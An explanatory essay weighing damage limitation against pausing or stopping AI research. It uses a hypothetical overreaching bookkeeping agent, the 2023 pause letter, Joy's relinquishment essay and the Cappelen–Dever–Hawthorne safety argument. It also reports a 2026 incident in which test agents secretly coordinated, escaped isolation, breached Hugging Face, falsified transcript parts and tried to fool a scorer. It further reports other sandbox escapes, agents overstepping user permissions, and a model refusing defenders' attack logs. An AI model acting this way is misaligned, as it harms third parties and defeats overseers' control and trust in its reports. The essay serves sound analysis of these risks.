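# Limiting the Damage of AI Failures or Stopping the Research: When Each Is Warranted

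## Two responses to dangerous AI research

People who find that a piece of artificial intelligence (AI) research can do harm have two broad ways to respond. They can continue the work and reduce the harm, which safety engineers call mitigation. Or they can stop the work, or advise whoever controls it to stop. Stopping has been called relinquishment, pause, moratorium and prohibition, terms that differ in meaning. The choice between mitigating and stopping comes up in company safety policies, open letters and draft treaties.

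Most of these definitions come from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Training is the process of repeatedly adjusting a model's internal numbers using examples, and a training run is one such process from start to finish. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at least roughly as capable as the most advanced existing models. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by using tools and acting on its surroundings, for example by creating files or giving tasks to other agents, with little or no human oversight. Alignment is a model's tendency to use its abilities in line with what people intend or value, though which people depends on the context.

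In a hypothetical case, a team at a software company is building an agent that keeps the books for small firms. When a customer asks for a list of overdue invoices, the agent produces a correct list. In about one run out of fifty, it also writes to the debtors, and once it granted one of them three extra months to pay, though nobody asked it to do either. The team can reproduce the fault but cannot predict which runs will show it.

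Mara, an engineer on the team, wants to fix and contain the fault. She thinks the team should let the agent send email only when the customer has approved the text, log every action, and add a switch that halts the agent mid-task. This is standard advice. The ten principles for managing agents in the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) include least privilege (an agent gets no more access than its task needs), interruptibility and human oversight. Jonas, who has read the same logs, thinks the company should not build such agents at all. In his view, the fault comes from giving software real accounts and loosely worded instructions, so an agent whose email is restricted will overstep in some other way. Mara wants to fix a defect in one product, while Jonas objects to a line of research, meaning a body of work with a shared aim or method, wider than one project and narrower than a field.

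The team's fault is ordinary. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 test tasks from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions. They ran each task on 24 combinations of model, settings and software, for 6,864 runs in total. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs, with rates ranging from 10.5% for the best combination to 26.6% for the worst. Letting the models reason for longer made almost no difference (19.1% against 19.3%).

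Mara's position has some support here. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This is only a correlation, since the runs in which agents ask may be the ones that would have gone well anyway. Agents can also ask when they don't need to. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, lists 276 cases of agents taking consequential steps without permission and 81 of agents stopping to ask when they should have continued.

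Jonas can cite *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), which attributes the problem to authorization rather than capability. Users rarely list what is off limits, so the agent has to guess, and even an agent that is able to do the task can guess wrong.

### The terms

| Term | Meaning | In the bookkeeping case |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | An event in which an AI system, or the people running it, causes harm that its makers did not intend | The agent gives a debtor three extra months, and the customer cannot pay wages |
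| Known failure type | A kind of failure that people have observed or described well enough to test for and guard against | Agents acting beyond their permission |
| Mitigation | Measures that make a failure rarer, smaller or easier to recover from while the research goes on | The agent cannot send an email until the customer approves it |
| Damage limitation | The part of mitigation that acts once a failure has begun, by detecting, containing and repairing it | An alarm freezes the agent after one unrequested email, and staff write to the debtor |
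| Pause | A halt with a stated end date or a stated condition for resuming | No new versions until the team has a test that catches the fault |
| Moratorium | A halt that a whole field or group of states observes together | Every maker of bookkeeping agents stops for a year |
| Discontinuation | Ending a line of research with no fixed date for resuming it | The company gives up agents that act on accounts and sells software that only recommends |

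The definition of failure used here is wider than the usual engineering one. Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, use the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's definition, in which a failure is a system's inability to perform its expected function. They distinguish it from an error, a standing condition that may lead to a failure. The distinction is useful because the bookkeeping agent has its error even in runs where nothing goes wrong. But the agent did perform its expected function, since the list of invoices was right, so a definition based on harm covers the case more easily.

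The table's definition of failure also excludes harmless oversteps, which it treats as warnings. Zhang and colleagues, however, hold that an agent wrongs its user by exceeding its instructions even if no harm follows, because the user has lost some control over what happens in their name.

The phrase "or the people running it" also means that we can call an event a failure before settling whether the system or a person was to blame. Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* describes an incident in which an agent at the company posted advice on an internal forum without the approval of the employee who had prompted it. Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers had access to company and user data they were not cleared to see. Meta's spokesperson blamed the employee who had not checked the advice.

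Scott and Yampolskiy classify failures partly by the stage of a product's life at which the fault was introduced. They include the concept stage, which such lists often omit and which concerns whether building the product was a good idea. Mara puts the fault in design or testing, and Jonas puts it in the concept. Later repairs cannot answer an objection to the concept, though they may make it less pressing.

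### What a call to stop has to specify

Suppose Jonas persuades the team to write to the company's board. "We should stop" would not be enough, because the board would need to know who should stop, what exactly they should stop doing, for how long, and what would allow them to resume. If any of these is missing, people can sign the same letter and mean quite different things by it.

Confusion is most likely over what is to be stopped. The team could cancel a release, such as the spring version, or the training run for the next model. It could also give up a method, such as rewarding the agent for every task it completes, or the aim of building software that acts without anyone's approval. Each of these is a bigger step than the one before. The range is even wider beyond a single company. The measures in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) run from bans on particular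 lines of algorithmic research to a worldwide halt in AI chip production.

The best-known call to stop is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that more than 30,000 people signed. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, published it in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4.

The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called on "all AI labs" to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the labs would not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium.

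The letter is weakest on when training could resume. The signatories wanted the labs and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, audited independently, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". But they did not explicitly require finished protocols before training resumed, and they did not assign anyone to judge whether the protocols were good enough. A lab could have waited until late September and started a larger training run with no protocols in place, and it would still have met the six-month minimum, the only firm number in the letter. That would have gone against the letter's spirit, since the signatories also wrote that powerful systems should be developed only once people are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable.

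The scope of the pause was also less definite than it looked, because there was no agreed measure of how powerful a model is. The institute suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), but did not name a threshold. It also conceded that the coordination it hoped for would take longer than six months. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the pause was supposed to be "verifiable", but there was no explanation of how anyone would verify it.

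Many people thought the letter was broader than it was. Bove (2023), in *A.I. pioneer Yoshua Bengio says Big Tech's arms race threatens*, described it as a moratorium on "advanced A.I. research", which would cover far more than a handful of very large training runs. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed it, complained in the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About* about people who thought it banned AI research. Public support for the letter is also hard to interpret. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), about 60% of people polled backed the six-month pause "on AI development", but the signatories had expressly ruled out a pause on AI development in general.

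The six months passed without a pause. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the institute's director, Anthony Aguirre, complained that the companies acknowledged they might need to pause but would not say when or how they might slow down. The same four questions apply to the pauses that AI companies made in 2026.

The institute's later Statement on Superintelligence, from 2025, has almost the opposite gaps. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability), so it defines what should stop by the aim of the work rather than the size of a training run. It sets no duration, but would allow the ban to be lifted once there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Under the definitions above, a prohibition with conditions like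 these is a pause, though it would effectively be a discontinuation if nobody could ever meet them.

### Stopping research and stopping deployment

A halt to research does not have to affect deployment, which means putting a system into use. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have stopped some research but left every product on the market. Mara and Jonas's company could do the reverse by withdrawing the agent from customers while the team keeps experimenting with fake accounts. If a fault does harm only when the agent handles real money, this removes most of the danger.

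Holding back a release removes much less of the danger if a model can do harm while its makers are still testing it, because it can't prevent harm that happens before release. For example, Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* reports that in July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations.

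*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an even earlier halt, before anyone trains a model that could acquire a dangerous capability, because the field has no reliable way to predict when that will happen. It also proposes restricting research, though it describes doing so as "normally a bad idea". The concern is that if algorithms keep improving, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough to build a dangerous system, and monitoring data centres would no longer help.

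### When the two responses combine and when they exclude each other

Mitigation and a pause go together quite naturally, because the pause can be the time in which people do the mitigating. The 2023 letter had this form. So do some company policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the AI developer Magic, which undertakes in the worst case to delay or pause development until it has mitigated or contained a dangerous capability. (The reviewers wanted more clarity about what would count as sufficient mitigation, and about the threshold that would trigger a pause. Those are the "what would allow resumption" part again, and the question of when the promise takes effect at all.)

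Stopping the research does not end the need to limit damage. If the company gives up bookkeeping agents, copies may still be running at customers' firms, and somebody has to monitor them and repair any damage they cause.

The two responses are incompatible only when they concern the future of the same line of research. Mitigation, as defined here, takes place while the research continues, whereas discontinuation ends it. Mara needs more versions of the agent to learn how it fails, but Jonas does not want anyone to build them. The company could pause the research, but it would still have to choose between the two responses afterward.

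Some people think certain risks warrant stopping research without weighing each case. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which rest on the claim that some risks are intolerable as a class and should be prohibited rather than managed. The criteria for deciding which AI risks, if any, belong in such a class need their own justification.

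### Relinquishment

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in *Wired*, brought the idea of deliberately giving up a technology into the debate about AI. Bill Joy was a cofounder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. His essay discusses robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology together because all three could produce things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a self-copying machine or organism can spread from a single accident, and Joy feared that small groups would be able to make one with knowledge alone.

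Joy considered mitigation through defensive "shields" and rejected it. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed an immune system for the biosphere, made of tiny machines that would find and destroy dangerous replicators. Joy replied that such a shield could attack the biosphere, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body, and that shields against the other technologies would have side effects at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves. He saw "relinquishment" as the remaining option, which meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His precedent was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries, because it reasoned that such weapons are hard to create but easy to copy afterwards.

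In terms of the four parts, the call had humanity for its "who" and some kinds of knowledge for its "what", with no end date and no test for resuming. It was a very sweeping call for discontinuation. Joy admitted that verification would be difficult for technologies with so many commercial uses. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, replied the same year in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) that the technologies were inevitable, and he argued for ethical guidelines and oversight. Both men argued partly by elimination. Joy chose stopping because he thought shields could not work, and Kurzweil chose guidelines because he thought stopping could not work. Neither premise is obviously true of AI research as a whole.

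Joy recommended a stop in the essay, but only someone with authority over the work can make one. Jonas can advise the board to discontinue the agents, but only the company can do it. Jonas can, however, leave the project without anyone's consent. This is unilateral discontinuation, which means stopping one's own work without waiting for others to agree or to stop. Joy did not do this in 2000. Joy worked on making software more reliable, which Joy believed made the world safer, and promised in the essay to stop if that belief changed, adding, "I can now imagine such a day may come."

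## How the damage of known failures is limited

Mara's proposals for the bookkeeping agent (customer approval, logging and a halt switch) are parts of a cycle that cybersecurity teams already use against break-ins. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out an early version of this cycle for frontier AI, with four stages: prepare, monitor, act, then recover and learn. It is meant for dangers that testing before release has missed, and for dangers that arise after release because users find new ways to run a model.

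### From naming the failure to changing the design

The cycle starts when somebody finds a failure and names it, and the name strongly affects what the fix covers. Mara's team could call its fault "unrequested emails" and build an email filter, but the filter would do nothing if the agent changed a due date directly in the accounts. The name "acting beyond permission" covers both the emails and the changed date.

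The team then estimates how often the failure happens and how much harm it does. If customers make 500,000 requests a year and the fault occurs in one of every fifty, that is 10,000 risky attempts. Most would do little harm (a debtor gets a reminder a week early) and a few would do a lot, so the team should look at the worst cases separately from the average. It should also decide beforehand how much risk it will accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) puts that decision in the planning stage, before anyone identifies, analyses, evaluates or mitigates a particular risk. One of its example safety goals is that no single failure should cause loss of life.

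Ziosi and colleagues found open problems at each of these stages. Most risk standards for AI date from before general-purpose models, and there is little stable scientific consensus on which to base new ones. Some emerging safety practices for frontier AI also fit badly with established risk management or may even undermine it. So a developer can complete the whole cycle and still have no agreed way to show that the risk remaining after mitigation is acceptable.

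Next, developers can place barriers in the training data, the model, or the software around it, or outside the company. Mara's approval rule is part of that software.

Some attempts will get past the barriers, so the team also needs a way to detect them. A follow-up to the 2023 framework, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), pairs the response with continuous logging and thresholds for acting. Without a threshold, an engineer who sees an odd email at night has to decide alone whether to stop a product that thousands of firms use.

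O'Brien and colleagues list five ways a developer can restrict a model: block particular users, limit how often anyone may use it, remove features, forbid certain uses, or shut it down. In one of their scenarios, a company raises its limit on requests per hour, which lets users build agents that run without interruption. Some of those agents end up in a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company brings back a limit but exempts customers such as emergency services, which it can do only because it had approved them in advance. A developer that can only shut the model down will hesitate to do so, since every customer would lose the product at once. Mara's team would probably cut off the agent's email and leave the invoice lists running.

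Then the team restores a version without the fault and uses the log to reverse the agent's changes to customers' accounts. It can't unsend emails, so it also tells the customers, the debtors who got the letters and, after a serious failure, regulators and other developers whose products may have the same fault. Last, the team changes the design and uses what it has learned in the next round of naming and estimating.

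### Why shared causes matter more than extra barriers

Suppose the team puts three barriers in front of the 10,000 risky attempts. A permission rule blocks emails that the customer has not asked for, a second model reviews the draft, and the customer approves it. Each barrier misses one attempt in ten. If they fail independently, the rule lets through 1,000 attempts, the reviewing model lets through 100 of those, and the customer lets through 10:

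10,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10

Now suppose that all three barriers rely on the same one-line summary of the email, which the agent writes. In 1% of attempts the summary is wrong, and it makes the email look like something the customer requested. The rule, the reviewing model and the customer all accept it, and 100 attempts get through. The other 9,900 face three barriers that work as before, and about 10 of them get through as well:

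10,000 × 0.01 + 9,900 × 0.001 = 100 + 9.9 ≈ 110

Failures have increased elevenfold, but testing the barriers one at a time would barely reveal the increase, because each barrier now misses 10.9% of attempts instead of 10%.

More generally, if a shared cause defeats all k barriers in a share c of N attempts, and each barrier independently misses a share m of the rest, then N × (c + (1 − c) × mᵏ) attempts get through. Adding barriers shrinks only the second term, so the total never falls below N × c, which is 100 here. A fourth barrier with the same weakness reduces the total from 110 to 101. If the team instead shows the barriers the email itself in most cases, and so cuts the shared cause from 1% to 0.1% of attempts, only 20 get through. The team could then remove one of the three barriers and still let through only about 110, as many as at the start.

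The 1% is invented, and a real team would struggle to measure it because shared causes are rare and often discovered only after they have done damage. The formula also understates the risk because it treats c as fixed, when an agent that keeps trying can search for a weakness the barriers share. If agents can pass on what they find, every later attempt can begin with knowledge of that weakness.

### The Hugging Face incident

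In July 2026, agents did pass on what they found, when models OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The test measured how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it in an isolated environment that was supposed to have no route to the internet, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Agents that should have been working separately found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet, and got into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. An internal research model did most of this, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, also took part.

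OpenAI also let three outside reviewers spend six days on its premises. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one was from the AI safety group Redwood Research. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they counted roughly 1,200 agents using the message channel, about 700 of which joined the attack.

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

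| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message channel, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The leaders of the July response were still unaware of the channel |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the test | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
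| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | They took the service offline, revoked credentials and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Tests resumed on 7 July |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face found an intrusion by an AI agent system, origin unknown | It closed the flaws, rebuilt machines, told the police and published a disclosure |
| 17 July | OpenAI learned of the disclosure | As a customer, it asked Hugging Face whether its own data was affected |
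| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to evidence that its agents were involved | It told Hugging Face and began shutting the test down |
| 21 July | | OpenAI told the public |

The process went wrong early, when OpenAI misclassified the incident. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue, and only later as a case of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. The response of 5 July fits the first reading. Staff closed the security holes they knew about and restarted the tests two days later with models that were just as inclined to look for new holes. On 8 July the agents were communicating again and had found another way out.

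Even the name OpenAI later settled on may mislead. OpenAI's technical report describes agents looking online for solutions to the test, but METR's reviewers concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so they could fool it. The check they were trying to get around did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test. A developer worried about stolen answers would hide them better, which would not have helped much here.

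The alert of 27 June is the clearest missed opportunity. People investigated it and traced the activity to the right test, but then let it run. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI concedes that weak escalation contributed to the incident and that some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

The incident also has a shared cause much like the one in the calculation. To measure full ability, OpenAI ran the models without the instructions, filters and reviewing model that surround its products, so one decision removed several barriers at once. The tests also ran without its chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out as it works. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software from its products could make attacks on infrastructure over a hundred times less likely. That is good evidence that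 these barriers work, but the tests ran without them. Detection was also exposed, because the 956 secrets that agents could read inside OpenAI included credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Hugging Face found the break-in without OpenAI's help. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI's public admission came five days after Hugging Face's disclosure. By the time OpenAI called about stolen credentials, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. The call was still useful because the matching credentials showed that the two companies were probably investigating the same event.

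Since the breach, OpenAI has cut back internet access for research systems, put risky code into stronger sandboxes, and begun requiring chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or tests tool-using models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It is also training models to stop, or to ask, when a task turns out to be impossible. For the most severe alerts, responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate may be generous, since the company already knew what to look for when it made it. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has not published the prompt it gave the agents, which outsiders would need to judge how far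 the instructions contributed to the breach.

### What damage limitation presupposes

Damage limitation works only if people notice the failure, the response is faster than the failure, people can contain it, its victims can recover, and what people learn from it applies to the next system. The Hugging Face incident gives some evidence on each condition, with mixed results overall.

Both companies noticed, though OpenAI did not understand what it had noticed until about a week after the breach. Much of what investigators know comes from the models' written reasoning, which often described quite openly what they were doing. Other records were less dependable. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they checked, METR's reviewers found small parts that agents had falsified. They also had so much material that they handed most of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The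 UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

In July, the failure outpaced the response. One agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face, and hundreds of others were using it within hours, while OpenAI took until 20 July to connect its agents with the breach. Hugging Face moved faster by using AI to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. But the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack logs because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the company had to switch to a model it could run itself.

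A 30-minute rule would be fast enough for a failure that spreads over hours, if people follow it. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the incident. The complaint, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, alleges that another agent later left its sandbox during training, on 20 September. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in. No court has tested these allegations.

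Containment depends on who controls the model. O'Brien and colleagues restrict their framework to models that people reach through an interface the developer runs, because a developer that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) cannot recall the copies. OpenAI expects open models to be comparable in ability to its own agents soon. OpenAI had full control of the research model and still needed more than a week to stop it everywhere. Staff reported that all work with that family of models had been shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July they found another copy running. Cleanup was also incomplete, and on 19 July agents in a separate test regained administrator access with keys that earlier agents had left behind.

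Hugging Face recovered well. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets apparently connected with the test. The company cannot make the copied code private again, but it can tolerate that.

This case is weak evidence about larger failures, because the victim was one company with its own specialists and everyone it might have called for help was unharmed. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that if essential institutions come to depend on the same models or infrastructure, their failures may be correlated. As with barriers, a shared cause could then disable several institutions at once, including those that would otherwise help the victims. The analysis is conceptual and gives no probability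 for such a failure, but it distinguishes disasters that people can recover from, however severe, from those that destroy the means of recovery. Damage limitation can do little once those means are gone.

The evidence is weakest on whether lessons from one failure carry over to the next, and some critics argue that mitigation makes the eventual failure worse. The repairs of 5 July held for three days. The research model had been in training while the earlier message channel and internet routes were open, and in some training runs agents earned rewards for getting answers by unintended means. The next system may therefore have learned this behaviour before staff could apply what they learned from the earlier failure. OpenAI says that future incidents may not resemble this one and that it is looking for methods that also work on unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. That is the right aim, but such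 methods are hard to test in advance.

Lessons also have to reach other companies. Meta, like Anthropic, said in the weeks after the attack that its models had hacked real systems during testing, Axios reported. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents of agents from major developers acting against their users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results. METR wants companies to track such cases systematically and let outsiders lead or review the investigation of the worst. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, had made 27 of those cases public, and refused to give investigators details of the full set, according to Smalley (2026), *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. If the state's figures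 are right, other developers have been unable to learn from more than fifty incidents. OpenAI told CBS News, for *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that it had been transparent and that every major lab has identified the same problem.

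## The argument that safety measures make the eventual failure worse

Suppose Mara's safeguards work, and the bookkeeping agent runs for five years without a serious fault. Firms that once trusted it with invoices now let it handle payroll, taxes and loans. If it fails now, it will do far more harm than it could have in its first month. *AI Safety* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2024) makes a general argument from this worry. It accepts that AI threatens human survival and argues that safety measures may increase the threat.

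The argument rests on an analogy with a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks a bystander for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk cannot get her to the top and only lets her climb higher before she falls, so a fall that would have broken a few bones may now kill her. The bystander should therefore refuse.

The version for AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur.
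2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. "Failure" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in this discussion. It means an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths, so the Hugging Face breach would not count. The second and third premises are about averages, so individual cases of good or bad luck don't refute them. Someone who falls from high up may land on pillows, and someone who falls from lower down may land on spikes, but higher falls still do more damage on average.

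Cappelen and colleagues object only to safety measures that people use to build more powerful systems. Their third premise is false of scalpels, for example, because sterilising a scalpel doesn't lead to more dangerous scalpels.

### The argument in numbers

Suppose the damage a system does when it fails is the square of its power. Without safety measures, the system first fails at power 2 and does 4 units of damage. With them, it reaches power 5 before failing and does 25. If the measures also halve the damage, 12.5 units remain, which is still more than three times the damage without them. If they cut it to a tenth, 2.5 units remain, and the measures are worth having. They break even when they cut the 25 units to 4, or 16%.

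Safety measures might also prevent the failure altogether. If they do so with probability q, and the system otherwise fails at power 5, the expected damage is 25 × (1 − q). This is less than 4 only if q is greater than 0.84.

That threshold depends heavily on the invented numbers. If damage equals power instead of its square, q has to exceed only 0.6, and if damage is the cube of power, q has to exceed 0.936. The size of the increase in power matters as much. If damage is the square of power but safety measures raise the power at failure from 2 to just 2.2, a q of 0.18 would be enough. So a defender of the argument needs to show that safety measures lead to much more powerful systems.

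Evidence from other fields suggests a smaller effect. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) cites the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 finding that drivers became more aggressive after seat-belt laws, and a later finding that youth ice hockey became rougher after helmet rules. Peltzman concluded that the riskier driving cancelled nearly all of the protection, so the seat-belt laws had not reduced highway deaths. Even a complete cancellation would not support the climbing argument, which depends on safety measures leaving people worse off than before.

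Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) provides a closer parallel. It calls Claude Mythos Preview the company's best-aligned model so far and rates its overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The model is more capable than its predecessors and works with less supervision. Anthropic also uses climbing to explain the higher risk, saying that a careful, seasoned mountain guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice would. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes this explanation. The example supports the second premise and shows that alignment and risk can rise together. It doesn't show that better alignment caused the extra risk, since Anthropic might have built an equally capable model with worse alignment.

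### Whether safety can improve faster than danger

Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies, which they call optimism, holism and mitigation. Optimists reject the first premise. They have to argue that safety can improve faster than danger grows. Arguing only that safety measures will make disasters rare isn't enough, because a rarer disaster also comes later, when the system is more powerful.

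Eventual failure is certain if the yearly risk levels off above zero, but the passage of time alone does not make it certain. With a constant 1% risk of failure each year, the chance of getting through a century without a failure is about 37%, and over longer periods it keeps falling towards zero. If the risk is instead 8% in the first year and halves every year after that, the yearly risks add up to no more than 16%, so the chance of never failing stays above 84%, however long people wait.

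The philosophers give three reasons to think it will stop falling, or won't fall fast enough:

- **Bottlenecks.** Safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, such as programmers, regulators and off switches, whose reliability has a ceiling.
- **The difficulty of near-perfect safety.** Hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye, while doing damage takes no such precision.
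- **Fluctuation.** If people use AI to improve safety, its power to protect and its power to harm may grow together, but sooner or later harm will pull ahead for a while, and the later this happens the worse it will be.

Bottlenecks are the most convincing of these. The OpenAI staff who traced an alert to the right test in June 2026, and then let the test run, were such a bottleneck. Still, a ceiling on reliability makes failure certain only in the very long run. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of having avoided failure would still be about 84% after 174 years. The fluctuation argument also assumes that safety's lead over harm stays roughly the same size. If the lead grows faster than the fluctuations, harm may never catch up.

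Shared causes of failure are a more immediate problem for optimists, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) warns. Three independent barriers that each stop half of all potential disasters together stop 87.5%, which is above the 84% threshold. If a shared cause defeats all three in a tenth of cases, the total falls to about 79%, below the threshold.

The first premise also has critics who doubt the danger itself. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) denies that anyone has shown that extremely powerful AI systems would enter into destructive conflict with humanity. Svarc was answering *AI Survival Stories* (2025), a later paper by Cappelen and Hawthorne with Simon Goldstein. The three reply that they never claimed to prove that alignment will fail, only that there is a real chance of it, which is much weaker than certainty. The first premise could still be true without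 any conflict between AI and humanity, because misuse or an accident could kill 10,000 people.

### What happens after the first failure

Holists accept that safety measures make the first failure worse, but they think we should count everything that happens, including the benefits of AI and the later failures. Some of them expect the benefits to outweigh even a catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues find this too speculative, since a system that can cure cancer can also make a virus. Other holists think we would learn more from a worse first failure, as a climber learns more from a broken ankle than from a bruise. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if chalk is bad for one climb, it is also bad for the next, and that lessons are subject to the same bottlenecks as everything else.

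The most interesting version of holism uses the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. We can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack fifteen times as deadly, but it lowers the total from 432,000 deaths to 430,000, so obviously we should do it. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the later attacks may not be certain, because the town may protect itself if the village is destroyed.

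The climbing analogy does not hold after the first failure, because AI developers continue from where they were instead of starting again from the ground as a climber would. Suppose damage is the square of a system's power. A system without safety measures fails at power 2, and its developers repair it and keep making it more powerful, with further failures at 3, 4 and 5. The total damage is 4 + 9 + 16 + 25 = 54. If safety measures prevent the first three failures, only the last remains. The first failure then does 25 units of damage instead of 4, but the total falls by more than half.

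The argument therefore works only if early failures end the climb, or at least slow it a lot. In July 2026 OpenAI restarted its tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. That is discouraging, but nobody died in that incident, and governments might react very differently to 10,000 deaths. Perhaps only a severe failure would make people stop, in which case a mild early one would achieve little. Cappelen and colleagues call this idea somewhat naive, but admit that they have no conclusive argument against it.

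### Softening the fall

The third reply is mitigation, which means putting a net under the climber. It is close to what this discussion has called damage limitation, and it challenges the second premise, because a fall from higher up need not be worse if something softens it.

Cappelen and colleagues accept that we should limit the damage in ordinary cases. For example, if we know that an AI system will infect Alice with a dangerous virus tomorrow, we should develop the antiviral. For very large disasters, they raise the same three difficulties again, and they think near-perfect safety is even harder to achieve after the event. It is easy to make a ripple by throwing a stone into a pond, but cancelling the ripple takes very precise work, and deaths cannot be reversed at all.

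These difficulties show only that mitigation has limits. To show that it does harm, the philosophers argue that it also affects when failures happen. It may delay them until systems are more powerful, or it may spread them out, with some coming earlier and others later. Spreading them out increases the average damage if damage rises steeply with power. For example, if damage is the square of power, a failure that is sure to happen at power 5 does 25 units of damage, whereas an even chance of failure at power 2 or power 8 does (4 + 64) / 2 = 34 on average. The mathematics is right, but the philosophers give no evidence that real mitigation spreads failures out like this. If mitigation doesn't change the power at which a system fails, it only reduces the damage, for example from 4 units to 2 at power 2.

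Near the end of their paper, Cappelen and colleagues also make an important concession. If handles fixed to the rock make a fall less likely and give a falling climber something to grab to slow down, they grant that climbing with handles could be a great idea, because the expected harm may be smaller even though the climber gets higher. In the example above, measures that halve the damage at power 5 need to prevent failure with a probability of only 0.68, instead of 0.84.

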